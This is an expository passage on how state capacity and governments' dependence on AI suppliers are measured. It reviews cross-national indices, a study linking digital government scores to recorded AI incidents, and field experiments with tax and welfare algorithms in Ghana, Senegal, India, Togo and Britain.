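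They define state capacity as the ability to perform the functions that most writers consider necessary for a modern state. These are protecting territory, keeping order, raising revenue, and providing the administration and basic infrastructure that an economy depends on. They group the abilities behind these functions into three dimensions: extractive capacity, to raise revenue; coercive capacity, to keep control by force where necessary; and administrative capacity, to develop policy, deliver services and regulate business. They leave out effects on society, the third of Soifer's readings, because measuring effects would make a state that had chosen not to use its power look as if it had none.

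The 21 indicators include total tax revenue as a share of GDP, military spending, the number of police officers, the share of territory the government controls, how often the state takes a census, several expert ratings of the bureaucracy, and Brambor and colleagues' information capacity index. One rating covers only 1960 to 1962 and another covers only 34 countries, but the typical country has data for 12 of the indicators in a given year.

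### One score from many readings

Like the information capacity index, Hanson and Sigman's score estimates a latent variable, and they treat each indicator as a noisy reading of it. Their measurement equation is

xₖᵢₜ = cₖ + Σⱼ λₖⱼ yⱼᵢₜ + εₖᵢ

Here xₖᵢₜ is the value of indicator k for country i in year t, and yⱼᵢₜ is the country's unobserved capacity on dimension j in that year. The number λₖⱼ describes how strongly the indicator responds to that dimension, and Σⱼ sums the effects of all the dimensions. The constant cₖ is the value of the indicator when capacity is zero. Zero is a point on the scale and doesn't mean that the state has no capacity. The error εₖᵢ covers everything else that affects the indicator.

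Suppose there is only one dimension and two indicators. The first has c = 0 and λ = 1, the second has c = 2 and λ = 0.5, and both have a typical error of 0.5. A country has a value of 1.2 on the first and 2.5 on the second. The first value implies a capacity of 1.2, and the second implies (2.5 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 1.0. The first counts four times as much, because it responds twice as strongly to capacity and the weight depends on the square of λ. The model also starts from the assumption that a country's capacity is probably near zero, and in this example that assumption counts as much as the second indicator. The estimate is therefore

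(4 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.0 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 = 0.97

With a dozen indicators, the starting assumption would matter much less.

The researchers don't know c, λ or the size of the errors either. They estimate all these unknowns together using Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a computer tries thousands of combinations of values, mostly ones that fit the data well. Hanson and Sigman typically ran five of these searches, or chains, at once. If the chains settle on the same range of values, the researchers can have some confidence in the answer.

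They tried the model with one, two and three dimensions, and only the one-dimensional version converged consistently. They conclude that the extractive, coercive and administrative sides of the state depend on each other too closely to separate in the data. A state needs money to pay police officers, for example, and may need police officers to collect it. This is plausible, but the result could also mean that the indicators are too crude to separate the three. Many of them are expert ratings, and an expert who thinks highly of a country's government may rate its courts, budget office and police generously.

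The weakness is easiest to see on the coercive side, as these correlations between the final score and some of its ingredients show.

| Indicator | Correlation with the capacity score |
|---|---|
| Statistical capacity (World Bank) | 0.83 |
| Bureaucratic quality (expert rating) | 0.81 |
| Law and order (expert rating) | 0.77 |
| Total tax revenue as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Information capacity index | 0.66 |
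| Census frequency | 0.59 |
| Income tax as a share of tax revenue | 0.57 |
| Military personnel per 1,000 people | 0.26 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | 0.03 |
| Trade taxes as a share of tax revenue | −0.67 |

The number of police officers is only very weakly related to the state capacity score. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak or threatened rulers hire more officers, so a large force may be a sign of trouble. They also suggest that training, organisation and technology matter more than the size of the force.

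### Ten letters to every country

Hanson and Sigman check their score against other measures of state capacity. It has a correlation of 0.91 with the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness. They left that rating out of their model because its sources overlap with theirs, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The correlation of −0.74 with the logarithm of the Myers index of age heaping is better evidence, because that index isn't based on experts' opinions of a government.

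Another test compares Hanson and Sigman's capacity scores with the results of an experiment in which four economists sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see which would be returned. About 60 per cent came back, after 228 days on average. Hanson and Sigman found that, among countries with similar incomes, one more point of capacity went with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher and a wait 69 days shorter. Their scores run from −2.31 to 2.96, so one point is a large but not enormous difference. Returning letters is routine work that governments don't do to impress anyone, so it is a rather good test of whether instructions reach the staff who carry them out.

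They also tested whether capacity in 1960 predicts how countries were doing in 2010, adjusting for income in 1960, democracy and tax revenue. Countries with capacity one point higher had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and 5.3 more years of life expectancy. They report that income per head was 59 per cent higher, but their coefficient of 0.59 is on a logarithmic scale, so the difference is about 80 per cent (e^0.59 = 1.80).

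The data end in 2015, so the scores can't show how language models have affected any state. Extending them would not be straightforward, because the model assumes that each λ is constant over time. The same tax ratio would therefore count equally for both of the invented tax offices, the one with a full staff and the one with a rented AI system.

None of the 21 indicators concerns suppliers. The rating of bureaucratic quality covers recruitment and training, so it might fall if a ministry stopped hiring valuers. Apart from that possible change, a government that could no longer collect the shop tax without its supplier would keep its score until the supplier left and revenue dropped.

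### Capable because successful

Several of the indicators are things a capable state should achieve, such as public order, control of territory and tax revenue. Counting them invites the circular reasoning that Brambor and colleagues wanted to avoid. *State Capacity as Power*, by Lindvall and Teorell, makes the same objection to much of the literature. It responds to earlier work, including a 2013 draft by Hanson and Sigman, but the final version of Hanson and Sigman's paper still has some of the same problem. Hanson and Sigman rejected school enrolment and infant mortality as indicators, partly because governments differ in how much they care about them, but kept law and order.

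Lindvall and Teorell start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. For a state that wants a shopkeeper to pay her tax, they distinguish three instruments, which they call sticks, carrots and sermons. With a stick, she pays if

u(paying) > u(evading) − u(punishment)

where u is the value she places on each outcome. A carrot, such as a discount for paying on time, adds to the left-hand side. A sermon, such as a campaign about the hospitals that the tax pays for, changes how she values paying and evading in the first place.

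Each instrument works better if the state has more of three resources: revenue, the human capital of its officials, and information. A fine is useless if the ministry can't tell who has paid, whereas a campaign needs no information about individual shopkeepers. Lindvall and Teorell define capacity as a causal link between policy and outcome. No one can observe that link directly, so they propose measuring the resources instead. In their view, Hanson and Sigman's three dimensions mix different kinds of things, because coercion is an instrument, administration is a resource, and taxation is a way of getting more resources.

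This removes much of the circularity but not all of it, because revenue is also an outcome of tax policy. Governments build up resources before they use them, as in Besley and Persson's model, so last year's revenue can help explain this year's road building without circularity, though it can't explain why the state is good at raising revenue.

Lindvall and Teorell want to multiply the resources, as Soifer does with his three factors. They suggest modelling the index on the production functions that economists use to relate a factory's output to its labour and machinery. Suppose a state scores 0.9 for revenue, 0.9 for information and 0.1 for the skill of its officials. The average is 0.63. A production function with equal weights takes the cube root of the product, which gives 0.43. Lindvall and Teorell say the index should depend mainly on the weakest link, but 0.43 is still more than four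 times the weakest score. Taking that idea literally would mean using the lowest score, 0.1.

A rented AI system doesn't fit neatly into any of the three resources. The ministry buys it with revenue, it does the work of officials, and it runs on information. If the ministry replaces its valuers with the system, an index of resources will fall as the valuers leave, even though the bills still go out on time. That fall is useful information, but it would also happen if the ministry had written the software itself and could repair it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to add a fourth resource, something like the systems a government controls, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

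### Websites, connections and schooling

States that score well on capacity also tend to score well on digital government. In Hanson and Sigman's data, one more point of capacity goes with 0.11 more on the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, after adjusting for income. That index runs from 0 to 1. UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, defines it as the average of three component indices:

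index = (online services + telecommunications infrastructure + human capital) ÷ 3

According to Infobae's *Cuáles son los 10 países que tienen el mayor nivel de desarrollo* (2026), the first component covers the availability and quality of online public services. The second covers the connections people need to use those services, and the third covers education and the population's ability to use digital technology. "Human capital" here therefore means the skills of the public, so this component wouldn't change if a ministry dismissed all its valuers. Lindvall and Teorell use the term for the skills of officials.

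The UN's 2026 survey, released on 19 November, ranked South Korea first, followed by Denmark and Singapore. The average score for 194 countries rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). Each country's score is the average of three components. Latvia, which came 26th, scored 0.9052, based on 0.8648 for online services, 0.9524 for telecommunications and 0.8983 for human capital, according to *Электронное государство* (2026) on the Latvian news site bb.lv.

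Suppose Latvia lost all its online services, so that the first component fell to zero. Its people would still have good schools and fast connections, so its score would be (0 + 0.9524 + 0.8983) ÷ 3 = 0.62. A country with no digital government would be only slightly below the world average for digital government. If the UN multiplied the components, as Lindvall and Teorell would prefer, the score would be zero.

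Dependence on a supplier is harder to detect than a complete loss. The UN's definitions of the three components don't consider who owns the software behind a service or whether officials could run the service without it. An online tax form that a foreign company operates counts for as much as one that the ministry built. If the company withdrew the form, the online services component would fall only at the next assessment, up to two years later. Xinhua reports that the survey discusses future AI systems that coordinate work across agencies and recommends that officials keep responsibility for decisions, but this recommendation doesn't affect a country's score.

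### What officials report about themselves

The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index covers more of a government's internal systems. The Bank's *WB GTMI 2025 Launch Event Presentation* (2025) lists 48 indicators, of which 17 concern core government systems, 9 public services, 6 citizen engagement and 16 the laws, skills and institutions that support the rest. The Bank scores each group separately and averages the four scores. If indicators count equally within their group, one on citizen engagement makes up about 4.2 per cent of the total (1 ÷ 24) and one on core systems about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 68). A government that wants a better ranking might therefore reasonably start with a consultation website before it replaces its payroll system.

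The 2025 edition covers 197 economies. According to the World Bank's data catalogue, officials in 158 of them answered the survey, and the scores for the other 39 come from public information. Officials know more about their own systems than outsiders do, but they also have a reason to make those systems sound good. The index uses all three components of the UN index as indicators, so high scores on both are not fully independent evidence.

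In the 2025 edition, the Bank added an indicator on ethical guidelines for AI and asked more questions about how much people use government systems. The questions about use are an improvement because they should distinguish a busy tax portal from one that few people use. They would not distinguish a portal the government can maintain from one it rents, and high use might even make dependence worse, since more people would lose the service if the portal closed. A government can also publish guidelines on AI without employing anyone who could take over the AI's work.

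Oxford Insights, a consultancy, scores how ready governments are to use AI. Its 2025 index has 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. According to *Data Critique*, a project page at the University of California, Los Angeles, the 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three groups. A change in a country's rank between the two editions may therefore come partly from the new method. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the Philippines rose to 49th of 195 countries with 57.76 points out of 100, despite low scores for infrastructure and resilience.

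This index comes closest to measuring dependence. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank that summarised the edition, says the infrastructure group assesses whether there is enough computing capacity "that the government can depend on over the long-term". In principle, a country whose access to computing became less secure should lose points here. But a government could have a national data centre with plenty of spare capacity and still rent every model that runs in it. If the owner of the models ended the contract, the government would lose the models but might keep its points, because it would still have the data centre. A government could also gain points for public sector adoption by renting AI for more services.

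An index could easily include questions about how many days the government would need to restore each important service if its supplier left, and when officials last rehearsed doing so. Most governments would be reluctant to answer, and some would guess, but those that had held a rehearsal could report the result.

### Forty entries on a list

Readiness is also different from use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes AI in its 2025 Digital Government Index. Its *Digital Government Outlook*, published in June 2026, draws on that index and covers 36 member states and 8 candidates for membership, according to ISOC LIVE's summary, *OECD - Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* says the AI score covers national strategies, oversight and ethics bodies, openness about algorithms, and how much governments use AI in their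 operations, policymaking and services. The score therefore combines plans with use, so a country with a strategy and an ethics board could score points before any office had used AI. The index has no data for Germany or the United States, which did not take part.

The UN survey found that only 27.4 per cent of the public services it assessed are fully digital, according to bb.lv. This figure doesn't measure AI use, because a human official may still decide an appeal that was completed entirely online.

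Some governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. The American federal government compiles an inventory from its agencies, and British departments publish transparency records that describe their algorithmic tools. These lists help citizens and auditors find out that a system exists, which is often the first difficulty. The number of entries is nearly useless as a measure of how much a government depends on AI, because a chatbot on trial in one office and a program that settles every claim in the country each count as one entry.

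Suppose the finance ministry lists 40 systems. Of these, 25 are pilots and 12 help officials summarise files and write letters. The other three handle cases: one calculates 2 million tax bills from fixed rules, one ranks shops for inspection, and one sorts 40,000 appeals into queues for officials to decide. The next year the ministry abandons 20 pilots and introduces an AI agent that decides the appeals itself. The ministry now relies on AI for decisions that its own staff used to make, but its list has shrunk from 40 entries to 21, and a newspaper might report that it had lost interest in AI.

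The effect of stopping each system is a better guide to which ones matter. If a pilot ends, the office goes back to its previous procedure. If a drafting aid disappears, officials write their own letters, more slowly. Without the ranking of shops, inspectors can choose at random or use their own judgement, though they will probably catch fewer cheats. If the agent that decides appeals stops, the ministry has no one assigned to handle its 40,000 appeals.

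The line between drafting and deciding is not always clear, since an official may sign whatever a language model writes. An inventory could record how many cases each system handles, how often officials change the result, and how long they spend on each case. These figures would be a better measure of a government's position than the number of systems, and the office using a system would already have most of them in its logs.

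### Fewer incidents or fewer reports

An inventory shows where AI is in use but not how often it goes wrong. Niu's history of Chinese courts suggests that an efficient secretariat can keep bad news from a ruler, and Niu looked for a modern version of this effect in data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu related each country's online services score in the UN index to whether the AI Incident Database recorded any incident there the following year. The database compiles publicly documented failures and controversies, mostly from press reports. Because each score is paired with the following year's incidents, the nine years of data give eight observations per country, or 80 in total.

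The models compare each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries, such as size, do not affect the estimates. They also account for a steady trend over the years.

| Outcome | Explanatory score, one year earlier | Coefficient (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498), p < 0.10 | 80 |
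| Any recorded incident, conditional logit | Online services | −6.337 (3.190), p < 0.05 | 48, from six countries |
| Incidents per million people (logarithm) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124), not significant | 80 |
| Concentration of AI talent (logarithm) | Human capital | 0.492 (0.261), p < 0.10 | 80 |

The first coefficient means that when a country's online services score rises by 0.1, the chance that the database records any incident falls by about 10 percentage points. With ten countries, this estimate is highly uncertain, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 1 point.

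The conditional logit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses only countries where the outcome changed, so it drops the four of the ten that had an incident in every year or in none. In the remaining six, the same rise of 0.1 cuts the odds of a recorded incident by nearly half (e^−0.634 = 0.53). A 50 per cent chance would fall to about 35 per cent. The result is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few countries. Niu calls the estimates suggestive and describes the exercise as a plausibility probe.

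Niu reads the third row as evidence that online services affect whether any incidents become public, but not how many do in years when some do. The number of observations doesn't fit this reading. Each of the six countries in the logit had at least one year with no incident, so a model restricted to years with incidents would have at most 74 observations. The third-row model has 80, which suggests that it includes years without incidents. In that case, the third row shows no clear relation between online services and the overall number of recorded incidents, which if anything weakens the main result.

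Another difficulty is that the UN doesn't publish its index every year. The lagged scores have to cover 2016 to 2023, but the UN lists surveys only for 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022 in that period. The scores for the other four years, 40 of the 80, must come from some method of filling in the gaps, which Niu does not explain.

How Niu filled in the years between surveys could affect the result. Suppose a country scores 0.80 in 2016 and 0.90 in 2018. If Niu carried the last score forward, the figure for 2017 is 0.80 and the score changes only every second year. If Niu drew a straight line between the surveys, the figure is 0.85, which includes half of an increase that wasn't measured until 2018. Niu used the previous year's score so that the supposed cause would come before the effect, and a straight line would partly undo that. With either method, the panel contains only about 40 separate readings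 of online services.

The UN also revises its method with each edition. If a revision lowered every country's online services score in the same year that newspaper interest in AI rose, the model could show a relationship where there was only a coincidence. Separate adjustments for each year could correct for such a sudden change, which a steady trend can't capture, but Niu uses them only in some supplementary models.

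Even a precise estimate would not settle the central question, because a failure is recorded only if someone reports it. Suppose a country has 20 AI failures a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of reaching the database. The chance of at least one record is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If better administration halves the failures to 10, the chance drops to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. If there are still 20 failures but officials get better at hiding them, so that each has only a 2.5 per cent chance of being reported, the chance drops to 1 − 0.975²⁰, which is also 40 per cent. Niu's data would look the same whether failures or reporting had fallen.

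Niu accepts this and calls it observational equivalence. To support the more pessimistic reading, Niu points to Australia and the Netherlands, which both had excellent scores for digital government while automated welfare systems did serious harm for years. These cases show that a high score is compatible with hidden failure, but not that it makes hidden failure more likely, since a country with few online services might have hidden its failures just as well in paper records.

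The database also includes failures by private companies, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and it is not obvious how a ministry's online services would keep these out of the news. Niu's supplementary models suggest that the database also reflects where reporters and users are. In these models, a country with twice the population of another is about 12 percentage points more likely to have a recorded incident. Countries with liberal market economies, which are mostly English-speaking, are about 30 points more likely to have one than countries with coordinated market economies. The main models remove permanent differences of this kind, but not changes such as a country's press starting to pay more attention to AI.

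To tell whether a country has fewer failures or just fewer reports of them, researchers would need to count failures without relying on complaints. An audit office could take a random sample of automated decisions each year, have experienced officials decide the same cases again from the original documents, and publish how many were wrong. If online services improved and both the error rate and the number of press reports fell, the country would have good grounds to think it was safer. If the reports fell but the error rate didn't, Niu's finding would reflect a modern administration rather than greater safety.

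## Field experiments in tax and welfare offices

A field experiment can estimate how a tax office would have done without its software, which a comparison of countries can't show. Researchers randomly choose which officials or neighbourhoods get a new tool, so that the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, and then compare their work. Economists have run such experiments with tax administrations in Ghana, Senegal and India. In one, officials with the tool collected twice as much tax as those without it. In another, audits chosen by an algorithm found about half as much evasion as those chosen by inspectors. The difference between these results seems to depend largely on what the officials already knew and what work the tool left to them.

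### Finding the house

In the average district of Ghana, only 27 per cent of properties have a number on a named street. One tax bill gives a property's location as "Opposite Presec School". For *Technology and Tax Capacity* (2022), Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues surveyed all 216 local governments in 2017 and found that the average one delivered 43 per cent of its property tax bills. Owners paid about 30 per cent of the bills they received, so about 13 in every 100 bills were paid.

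The experiment took place in Madina, a fairly affluent and urban district, in March and April 2021. Each of its 56 collectors received about 145 printed bills for a small area and had six weeks to deliver them and collect the money. Twenty-eight of them, chosen by lottery, also got a tablet with a digital map. The tablet showed the locations of the collector and one chosen property. It didn't plan a route, suggest whom to visit or learn from data, so it was simpler than any of the three kinds of AI system. The collectors still had to find their way, persuade the owner, take the cash and write the receipt. They kept 8 per cent of what they collected, on top of a base salary.

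| Outcome | Without a tablet | Effect of the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Bills delivered per collector | 80.7 | +21.5 (27%) |
| Tax collected per collector | 829 cedis | +856 cedis (103%) |
| Households that think local collectors take bribes | 13.9% | +11.6 points (95% interval: 4.0 to 19.2) |
| Estimated unofficial payment to a collector | 11.6 cedis | +6.2 cedis (95% interval: 0.1 to 12.2) |

The experiment had only 56 collectors, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. But the effect on tax was statistically significant every day from the second week onward, and a smaller pilot in 2019 found a similar rise of 79 per cent. After subtracting the running costs of the tablets, the gain in the main experiment was 96 per cent. That figure excludes most of the cost of the property register behind the map, which a private Ghanaian firm and the local government built from aerial photographs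 and visits.

Tax collections rose four times as much as bill deliveries, which Dzansi and colleagues explain by how the collectors used their time. Collectors with tablets spent 63 per cent less time on each bill they delivered. They worked the same hours as the others, so they had two and a half times as many hours for everything else, and they spent some of these on more and longer visits to owners. They learned from these visits who had ready money and who understood the tax, and they went back to those people. A model of the collectors' choices predicts that the tablet raises collections by 77 per cent, but by only 46 per cent if collectors divide their time as they did before. A good part of the gain therefore came from how collectors chose to use the time the tablet saved.

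This knowledge about households is a kind of state capacity, but it is in the collectors' heads. Madina moves its collectors to new areas after each six-week campaign, so unless they write down what they have learned, the next collector has to learn it again.

The collectors may also have used some of their spare time to ask for bribes. The evidence is indirect, because the survey asked households whether collectors in their area were likely to demand unofficial payments or pocket tax money, but a rise of nearly 12 points is hard to dismiss. IGC's *The promise and pitfall of technology*, an article about the experiment, says the tablet seems to have strengthened the collectors' bargaining position, particularly with poorer households. In the pilot, by contrast, some of the extra revenue seemed to come from reduced leakage, according to IGC's *Technology and local tax capacity*.

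Bribery seems to have risen along with revenue, even though software cannot take bribes. But the amount paid in bribes rose by less than a quarter of the increase in tax that households reported paying, so the local government still gained.

### Setting the value

In Dakar, the capital of Senegal, the tax administration knew little about what properties were worth, since few owners report a sale or a rental contract. In the areas studied by Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) in *Discretion versus algorithms*, about 15 per cent of owners were on the tax register and 9 per cent paid. The administration began its first digital property census in 2021, and the researchers used it to compare three ways of estimating a property's yearly rent, on which the tax is based.

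The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In 47 neighbourhoods, officials judged each property's value on the spot, as they had always done. In the other 47, officials recorded each property's features, and an algorithm combined these with satellite data to predict its rent. For these neighbourhoods, the researchers also calculated what a second algorithm would have predicted from location and built area alone, without any input from officials. Certified real estate assessors valued 2,289 of the properties, and the researchers treated these valuations as correct.

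The first algorithm reduced the average gap from the assessors' values by 45 per cent, and the second reduced it by 56 per cent. The second did better because officials had entered some of the features wrongly. Both also shifted the tax towards owners of expensive properties. Under the tax code, the owners of the most expensive fifth of properties should owe 8.6 per cent of the yearly rent. Under the officials' valuations they owed 1.7 per cent, roughly what they would owe if officials recorded a fifth of the true rent. The owners of the cheapest fifth owed 3.8 per cent. The first algorithm raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2 per cent, and the second raised it to 6.6 per cent.

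Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that the officials undervalued expensive properties because they lacked knowledge of the market, and that collusion with owners was not the main cause. To test whether rich owners had paid for low valuations, the researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked for values, in a setting where nobody could gain from the answer. The officials still undervalued the expensive ones, as they had in the street. They also valued the same property 31 per cent lower when the researchers described the owner as retired. The case for the algorithm in Dakar therefore depends on its better information about the market, and hardly at all on its being harder to bribe.

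The test is partly circular because the algorithms learned from 4,916 valuations by assessors, and the researchers then judged them against valuations by assessors. If assessors tend to overstate the rent of seaside villas, the algorithm will too, and its error will look like accuracy. The researchers tested the algorithms on properties not used in training. They also trained versions on values from their own surveys. These versions predicted less well but still did better than the officials.

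Officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, and their accuracy came closer to the algorithm's when they had met the owner. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials if the government wants to avoid overcharging poor owners, and using the second algorithm for the rest. The ministry would presumably have to use the algorithm's estimates to identify the cheapest fifth. This division would keep some valuers in practice, but not on expensive properties, where they make their largest mistakes.

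Assessed amounts were 68 per cent higher than under the officials' method, and the tax that owners paid for each franc spent on assessment rose from 8.5 to 35 francs. The treasury, a separate administration, still had to distribute the bills and collect the money. When the researchers showed taxpayers hypothetical bills, their willingness to pay did not differ significantly between values set by an official and values set by an algorithm.

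### Choosing whom to inspect

Senegal's tax administration also tried an algorithm for choosing which firms to audit, with the opposite result. In their registration of the trial, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) noted in advance that inspectors know things about firms that are in no database, but that letting them use this knowledge also lets them discriminate. Inspectors therefore selected half of the year's audits, and a risk score selected the other half. A score of this kind adds up warning signs, such as imports far larger than a firm's reported sales. According to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), the data included customs records, treasury payments and third-party reports of firms' sales. The algorithm only listed firms to audit, and people still had to carry out the audits.

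*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audits on the algorithm's list were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 per cent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The paper estimates that a more advanced model that learned from data would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the abstract, Bachas and colleagues reported that the algorithm's choices uncovered 89 per cent less evasion than the inspectors' choices. The later figure is 47 per cent. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who reviewed *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank, reran the paper's code and reproduced every exhibit in the main text. This confirms that the code produces the paper's results, but not that the revised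 estimate is the best one.

Some of the shortfall could come from inspectors carrying out fewer of the audits that the algorithm chose. If they completed 70 of every 100 audits they had chosen themselves but only 53 of every 100 chosen by the algorithm, the algorithm's list would yield 24 per cent less, even if each completed audit found the same amount. That would explain a large share of the 47 per cent shortfall, but not all of it. Firm size may also matter. *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), a working paper on the same experiment, found similar rates of evasion among the firms chosen by inspectors and those chosen by the algorithm, but the inspectors had picked larger firms. On that evidence, the inspectors were no better than the algorithm at identifying evaders, but they were better at choosing firms where more money was at stake.

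Knebelmann and colleagues give two reasons why an algorithm beat officials at valuing property in Dakar but lost to them at choosing audits. First, highly skilled tax officials chose the audits, whereas the officials in the property census knew little about rents. Second, the valuation algorithm could learn from thousands of correct valuations, because the government could pay assessors to produce them. Nobody could supply a similar list of firms that had evaded tax, so the audit score followed international practice. This suggests that a government can expect most from a model where its own staff are weak and someone can check the right answer cheaply, and that it should be slow to replace its inspectors where neither condition holds.

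A field test in India found a weakness at a later stage, in how the tax office used correct answers. The test targeted bogus firms, which exist only on paper and sell false invoices. Suppose value added tax is 10 per cent, and a wholesaler buys goods for 600,000 rupees and sells them for 1 million. She owes 100,000 − 60,000 = 40,000 rupees. If she also buys a false invoice for 300,000 rupees of goods, she can deduct another 30,000 and owe only 10,000. She evades the tax by using the kind of paper trail that is supposed to make it self-enforcing. Reich (2019) cites press estimates that such fraud cost Delhi about $300 million a year, and notes that the tax office kept no organised record of which firms officials had inspected or how often they had been right.

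*Is Model Accuracy Enough* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a field test in "an Indian state" of a model trained on several years of tax returns. Officials visited firms that the model flagged and confirmed that it was good at finding firms that did not exist. Yet the inspections led to no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax. The abstract does not name the state, but ICTD's project description, *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*, names Punjab as the intended partner. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) had earlier simulated a model on Delhi's tax data and planned to extend the work to Punjab and Tamil Nadu.

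The researchers could see this because they had left a random group of firms uninspected. In an invented example, inspectors visit 100 flagged firms and find that 80 don't exist, and the department cancels 45 registrations. If the department's ordinary work also leads it to cancel 40 registrations among 100 similar firms that nobody visited, the model and the inspections together account for only 5 cancellations. The absence of a significant effect in the actual experiment does not prove that the true effect was zero.

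Barwahwala and colleagues blame selection bias and friction between the model and the department's existing procedures. Selection bias could matter because a model that learns from the bogus firms a department has already caught may be best at finding those the department would have caught anyway. On friction, Bullock and colleagues, who discuss the test, say the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the flags and acting on them. The model improved the state's information but did little for its ability to act. A government that measured its progress by the model's accuracy would have missed this.

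### Choosing whom to help

Togo used a model to decide who should receive emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government had no register of poor households, but most adults had access to a mobile phone. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) describes the method. Interviewers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, and a model learned which patterns of phone use were associated with poverty. The model then estimated the poverty of every other subscriber, and the programme sent money by phone to those ranked poorest in the districts the government had chosen.

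The researchers used the survey, rather than random assignment, to work out how many poor people each method would miss, which they call errors of exclusion. The phone method made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than the options the government was considering, which selected people by where they lived. It made 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that need a full social register, which Togo did not have. If the phone method missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the geographic options would miss 52 to 63 and the register-based methods 37 to 46. The phone data were a good substitute in an emergency, but a state with a decent register would have reached more poor people.

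Togo's government depended on phone companies for the records, on university researchers to train the model, and on the charity GiveDirectly to help deliver the aid. Officials decided which districts would qualify, but they could not have repeated the selection without these partners, at least at the time. Knebelmann and colleagues add that the Togo study could not fully investigate why the alternatives performed poorly, which matters to a government choosing between buying a model and repairing its own records.

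### Minutes saved and work done

Trials of language models in government offices have mostly measured time savings reported by users, a weaker measure than tax collected or errors of exclusion. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents and summarises meetings. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and those who enjoy a tool may overestimate the time it saves.

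The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot licences to about 1,000 of its staff in the same months and examined users' work as well as their opinions. Its *Evaluation of the M365 Copilot pilot* (2025) found that users summarised reports faster and better than non-users. Users made slides faster but less accurately, and were both slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made users more productive. It observed only a small number of tasks, and newer models may well do better at spreadsheets.

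Even an accurate count of the minutes saved would not show what an office gains, because the gain depends on how officials use the time. In Ghana, the benefit of the tablets depended on collectors spending their spare hours on visits. An official who saves 26 minutes on letters might decide another appeal, check her own decisions more carefully, or go home on time. The extra checking could be the most valuable of these, but it would not show up in the number of cases closed. Researchers testing a drafting tool in the shop-tax office should therefore assign access by lot, count the appeals each group decides, and have experienced officials review a sample without knowing who had the tool.

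### What would remain

The results of each study come from a period when the tool was working, usually with the people who had designed or adapted it close at hand. In Dakar, the researchers had developed the census software with the tax administration. In Madina, a research team spent six weeks collecting surveys and randomly checking the collectors' daily reports. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a tool helps, but it may somewhat overstate the benefit for an ordinary office, where staff can't call an economist when a map is wrong. It also leaves open what the office could do if the tool stopped working, which probably varies a good deal.

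| Tool | What would remain if it stopped | What people would have to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Maps on tablets in Madina | The printed bills, and whatever collectors remember or wrote down | Find properties from landmarks |
| Valuation algorithm in Dakar | The values already on the tax roll | Estimate the rent of new or altered properties |
| Audit score in Senegal | Inspectors who already choose half of the audits | Choose the other half |
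| Bogus-firm model in India | The inspectors, and the cases they have confirmed | Look for suspicious returns by hand |
| Phone model in Togo | The list of people who have already received aid | Select people by district, or visit them |

Senegal's audits would be least affected, because inspectors continued to choose half of the programme during the experiment. In Dakar, the loss would be small at first but grow as rents changed. The administration could limit it by keeping its own copy of the algorithm. A version that needs only location and built area would be easier to maintain than one that relies on officials' notes. Togo could pay people already on the list but would struggle to find the newly poor, whom an emergency programme most needs to find.

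Six weeks is also too short for people to lose a skill. A collector in Madina who had found houses from landmarks for years would still know how at the end of April. After five years with a tablet, she might have forgotten, and the office might have hired colleagues who never learned. An ordinary trial can't detect this change, because it compares people who have the tool with people who don't, and nobody switches groups.

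### A trial that takes the tool away

Researchers would have to withdraw the tool from some offices that rely on it to find out what an office has retained. Suppose the shop-tax ministry has 84 district offices and is about to introduce an AI system that values premises and prepares the bills. The ministry draws lots to divide the offices into three groups of 28. The first group never gets the system, the second gets it and keeps it, and the third uses it for two years and then loses it for three months. The table shows invented results.

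| Offices | Correct bills a week per office in year two | During the three months |
|---|---|---|
| Never have the system | 500 | 500 |
| Keep the system | 900 | 900 |
| Lose the system | 900 | 350 |

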